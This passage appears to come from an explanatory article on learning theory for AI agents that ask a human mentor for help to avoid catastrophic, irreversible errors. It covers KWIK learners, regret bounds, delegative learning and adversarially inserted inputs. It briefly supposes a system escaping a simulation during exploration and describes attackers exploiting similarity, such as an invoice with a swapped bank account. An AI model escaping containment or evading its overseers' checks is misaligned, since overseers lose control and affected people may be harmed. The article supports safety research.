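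An agent can sometimes confine itself to harmless errors, as it did to avoid the faulty heater. Sayedi and colleagues give an efficient method for doing this when a rule forbids any order with one or more warning signs, but the agent doesn't know at first which features are warning signs. The agent sorts features into known warning signs, known harmless features and undecided ones. When an order has no known warning sign, the agent buys if there are no undecided features, asks if there is one, and skips the order if there are two or more. Every error is then an unnecessary skip, which shows that at least two undecided features are harmless, and every question settles one feature. With 1,000 features, the agent makes at most 500 errors, and its errors and questions together never exceed 1,000.

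These results assume that the intended rule is on the list, and a slightly wrong list is enough to remove the guarantee of zero errors. Suppose the owner has a spending limit but makes three exceptions somewhere in an unlimited catalogue. An agent that knows the limit must either ask about every new item or stop asking at some point, after which an adversary can present the three exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the intended rule may differ from some candidate in up to l situations, there are classes on which any learner that asks only finitely often makes at least l errors. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, it makes at least l + d.

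### Questions when most situations are random

The agent needs to ask 1,023 questions only if prices arrive in an unusually unfavourable order. It has to ask only when a new price falls between the highest price the owner has permitted and the lowest she has forbidden. Either the cautious or the bold agent would have erred at any such price, so if prices are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of a question in round t is at most 2/t. The agent therefore asks at most about 14 questions in 1,000 rounds and 28 in a million, on average, and never makes an error, even if the owner's limit can be any real number.

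Balsubramani describes a case in which caution keeps requiring many questions. Suppose each item has a price and a weight, and a straight line separates the permitted items from the forbidden ones. All permitted items lie on one gently curved arc and all forbidden items on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. The arc sticks out slightly between any two permitted items the agent has seen, so some line fits all the answers so far but forbids a new item in the gap. Practically every new item is therefore permitted by some fitting lines and forbidden by others, so the agent has to keep asking. An ordinary learner that picked any line between the two arcs would make no errors, but it would have no guarantee of this in advance.

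An attacker can also insert any number of situations among the random ones. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses this case, building on work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty (2023). The attacker cannot falsify the answers, and the learner never finds out which situations were inserted. The analysis counts every error, but counts questions only when they concern ordinary situations. Guarantees can then depend on the VC dimension, whereas a fully adversarial sequence would require the Littlestone dimension. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary situations, the results cover every class with finite VC dimension. Otherwise they rely on the structure of particular classes.

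The spending limit shows that insertions do little harm in this model. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 10,000 quotes come from attackers, an agent that asks makes no errors. It asks, on average, at most about 19 questions about the 9,900 ordinary quotes.

The owner still has to answer the questions that the theory does not count. With real-valued prices, an attacker can place every quote in the remaining gap, so that each one causes a question. A single answer is also less conclusive if it may be false. Heinzler extends the analysis to random false answers for thresholds such as spending limits. The main difficulty there is deciding when the evidence is strong enough to rule out a candidate.

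### A mentor and a measure of similarity

KWIK learners wait until all candidates agree, which may never happen for large classes. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead asks when a situation is unlike those in which it has already received help.

In round t, the agent faces situation x<sub>t</sub> and takes action a<sub>t</sub>. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, is μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). The product of these probabilities over all T rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the individual probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

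The agent can learn only from a mentor, who has a fixed rule m for what to do in each situation. When the agent asks, the mentor shows it the action m(x<sub>t</sub>), and the agent takes that action. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R<sub>T</sub> = ∏<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, m(x<sub>t</sub>)) − ∏<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

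The agent's expected total regret should approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, and so should the share of rounds in which it asks. The regret goal is much stricter than the usual one, which only requires the average regret per round to approach zero.

If any wrong action could mean certain ruin, these goals would conflict even for price bands and random prices, as the example with the narrow permitted band showed. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, and there is a number L such that for any two situations x and x′,

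|μ<sub>t</sub>(x, m(x)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

The mentor's action for a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. Suppose price is the only input, scaled so that the range from $0 to $1,023 has length 1, and L is 1. If the agent treats a $310 item the way the owner treated a $300 item, it adds at most about one percentage point to the risk.

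### Why similarity alone is not enough

An agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret of any such agent approaches 1. This holds even if situations are uniform random draws and the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

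The proof divides the range of situations into equal sections and picks at random, independently for each section, which action is right. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and reaches the maximum danger L allows in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the right action in any other.

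Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100 per cent.

The adversary has to choose a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, errors would be so close to the edges that an agent guessing everywhere would survive with a probability of about 88 per cent. A suitable number always exists if questions make up a shrinking share of the rounds.

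### When the agent should ask

The impossible case requires mentor rules with more and more independent parts as T grows, so no single VC dimension covers them all. Plaut and colleagues' main algorithm works if the agent knows a class that contains the mentor's rule, and either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension v and the situations are smoothed. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, is possible under the same conditions.

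The algorithm first replaces the class with a finite set of rules that approximates it, and gives each rule a weight. A number ε controls how cautious it is. In each round it does the following:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer. This is the version of Hedge that learns from randomly checked decisions.
2. If it did not ask, it draws one rule at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this rule proposes.
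3. It compares the current situation with the stored ones in which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest is more than ε<sup>1/n</sup> away, it asks, follows the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of times the agent departs from the mentor's rule to about εT, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The comparison with stored situations limits the added risk of each departure to Lε<sup>1/n</sup>. Multiplying these two limits gives the bound on regret. A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but the agent then asks more questions.

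With their choice of ε, T<sup>−2n/(2n+1)</sup>, the regret is at most of order

T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup> log T,

and the number of questions grows roughly like T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup>. For a million rounds and a single input such as price, this gives a regret of about 0.14 and 100,000 questions, ignoring constants. The agent asks at random in a tenth of the rounds and treats a price as familiar if it has an answer within about 10 cents. After a billion rounds, the regret bound is down to 0.02, and the agent asks in about 3 per cent of rounds.

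With ten inputs, the guarantee for a million rounds is uninformative, because it bounds regret at 7.2 and a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1. The agent asks roughly 720,000 questions and still has to treat situations within 0.27 of each other as familiar, on a scale where each input ranges from 0 to 1. This is because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Placing an example within 0.0001 of every point takes on the order of 10,000 examples on a line but 10<sup>40</sup> in ten dimensions. The regret bound for ten inputs falls below 1 only after more than 10<sup>41</sup> rounds.

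For simple rules with a single input, Plaut and colleagues also have a method whose bounds have no hidden constants. It covers spending limits that can be any real number, even when an adversary chooses the prices, although this class has infinite Littlestone dimension. The agent divides the prices into narrow buckets, asks once in each bucket where a price falls, and reuses the answer for other prices in that bucket. After using a bucket many times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in each half. The agent can err only in a bucket that contains the owner's limit, and such buckets keep shrinking. With L = 1 and a million prices, 20,000 initial buckets keep the number of questions to at most 100,000 and the added risk of catastrophe to at most 1 per cent. The method works because local generalization makes errors very close to the limit almost harmless.

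### Actions that change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. In other settings, a bad decision can lead the agent to a sequence the mentor would never have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov decision processes, in which the next situation, or state, depends on the current state and the action. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent.

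A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to a state with high reward forever, and the other to a state with low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which, and once it tries one, it can never leave the resulting state. Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the agent with the best rule on the states that the agent reached. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. The same flaw let a supplier raise its prices without increasing the office agent's regret. The 2025 paper instead runs the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares the two total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of almost T.

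The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one:

- A learner that needs feedback in every round can learn from random questions instead, if it ignores the other rounds. Asking in a share p of the rounds multiplies its regret bound by about 1/p, as random audits do.
- A learner that does well on average can avoid catastrophe if it also asks in unfamiliar states.
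- Any learner that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

The last reduction needs no change to the algorithm. When the learner acts without asking, its action may make some next states more likely than the mentor's action would. Local generalization, which now also applies to these probabilities, limits the difference. The proof treats being diverted from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the total probability of diversion stays below R, and a diverted learner loses at most one unit of reward in each of T rounds, the expected loss is at most about RT (the exact bound is (T + 1)R).

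The result is a regret of order T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup> log T, with a number of questions that grows like T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. As T increases, both become a vanishing share of the rounds. For a million rounds, the two papers' bounds compare as follows, again without constants:

| | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of catastrophe, first paper | 0.14 | above 1 (no guarantee) |
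| Questions, first paper | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Added chance of catastrophe, second paper | 0.44 | above 1 (no guarantee) |
| Questions, second paper | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Lost reward out of a possible million, second paper | 437,000 | above a million (no guarantee) |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest that collecting examples before deployment could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. For now, the theorem is valuable mainly because it proves that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help where errors are irreversible and the number of states is infinite. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no one had shown this before.

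### Learners that start with a prior

Other researchers have the learner use a prior to decide when to ask. The prior assigns initial probabilities to the possible worlds or mentors, and the learner updates these as evidence comes in. The learner can then ask when the likely candidates differ on something dangerous.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state from which an agent cannot recover. If an environment may contain traps, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further assumptions, even when there are only finitely many possible environments. Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser, and proves a regret bound for the case where there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states.

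The adviser in Kosoy's model must take only safe actions, but doesn't have to be skilled. As long as the adviser has some chance of taking the best action, the agent can eventually earn as much reward as an optimal agent, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy's stronger guarantee depends on the assumption that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible environments. The agent has to compute the probability of every environment on the list, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so it would provide no guarantee if there were infinitely many states.

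Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose a learner that needs a prior over demonstrators, not over worlds. It imitates a demonstrator and tries never to do anything she would not have done. In each round, it takes the most probable models of her and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks her what to do with the remaining probability. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the demonstrator buying an item. The learner then buys it with probability 0.3, skips it with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6. If any of the three models is accurate, the learner is no more likely than the demonstrator to buy or to skip the item without asking.

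This guarantee holds only if the accurate model is among those the agent consults. Consulting more models makes the agent less likely to leave out the accurate one, but it must ask more often. Each answer provides evidence about the models, and the agent asks less often as they come to agree. The agent inherits the owner's mistakes along with her caution, so it is at best as safe as she is.

Carey's *Online Learning 2*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, requires prior knowledge about where the dangers are. The learner must pick one of several rules for acting in the real world. Before that, it goes through an exploration phase, in which catastrophic choices do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because people evaluate them without carrying them out.

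Dangerous situations may be extremely rare. If developers can tolerate only a one-in-a-billion risk, testing a rule on ordinary situations takes on the order of a billion trials or more. Carey's learner instead has a guess about which situations are most likely to make each rule fail. This guess must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it understates the likelihood of any dangerous situation by at most a known factor. If that factor is 100, testing takes on the order of 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, trials, whatever the tolerated risk. According to a reply in the comments, the square is almost certainly unnecessary.

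The post acknowledges that these requirements are hard to meet. Finding a guess with a grain of truth for every rule and every situation may be very difficult. The separation into two phases also fails if the system can escape from the simulation, because errors during exploration can then cause harm.

The three approaches rely, respectively, on a complete list of environments, an accurate model of one person, and a rough map of the dangers. Plaut and colleagues avoided priors because the calculations become intractable in complex environments. But their agent also has to start with the class of possible mentor rules and a way to measure how similar two situations are.

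### The mentor's limits

A mentor who is almost always safe may still not be safe enough. Suppose the mentor's decisions carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round. Over 10,000 rounds, she has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

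The mentor also has to answer at once. If the clinic's owner is asleep when the refrigerator fails, the vaccines spoil while the agent waits for her reply, so asking is no longer safe. An agent can be designed to wait only in situations where waiting is harmless, but somebody has to know in advance which situations those are.

The number of questions also affects the quality of the answers. In the example with 1,000 copies of the agent, each making one decision an hour, a 10 per cent rate means 100 questions an hour, but a mentor who spends a minute on each can answer only 60. If she starts approving requests without reading them, the theorem still holds, but its standard changes, because it compares the agent with the answers she actually gives. The same problem arises with the owner who forgets the $40 delivery charge, since an agent that asks her about every purchase will exceed her real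 limit just as she does.

### The wrong class and the wrong distance

If the mentor's rule is not in the class of rules the agent knows, a KWIK learner can lose its guarantee after one misleading unanimous vote. For Plaut and colleagues' agent, local generalization still limits the risk added by each error, but this only helps if errors remain rare. With one input, a million rounds and L = 1, each error adds a risk of up to 1 in 10,000. If the class is wrong and the agent errs in 1 per cent of rounds, the 10,000 errors could raise the risk of catastrophe to 63 per cent.

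The assumption about similarity, called local generalization, is harder to check. Plaut and colleagues note that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would violate the assumption. They argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the description itself. They admit that measuring this distance amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

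The office agent could easily have the wrong measure of distance. If the account holds $300, a $301 purchase overdraws it and a $299 purchase does not, so purchases $2 apart in price can differ greatly in danger. Adding the account balance to the description would help, but the extra dimension increases the number of questions. Leaving out irrelevant details keeps that number down, but only someone who already knows what makes a purchase dangerous can tell which details are irrelevant.

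Attackers can exploit any dangerous case that looks similar to safe ones. Suppose a regular supplier's invoice arrives with the usual layout, items and prices, but a different bank account number. An agent that compares the text of invoices would find it almost identical to dozens the owner has approved, and would pay it without asking.
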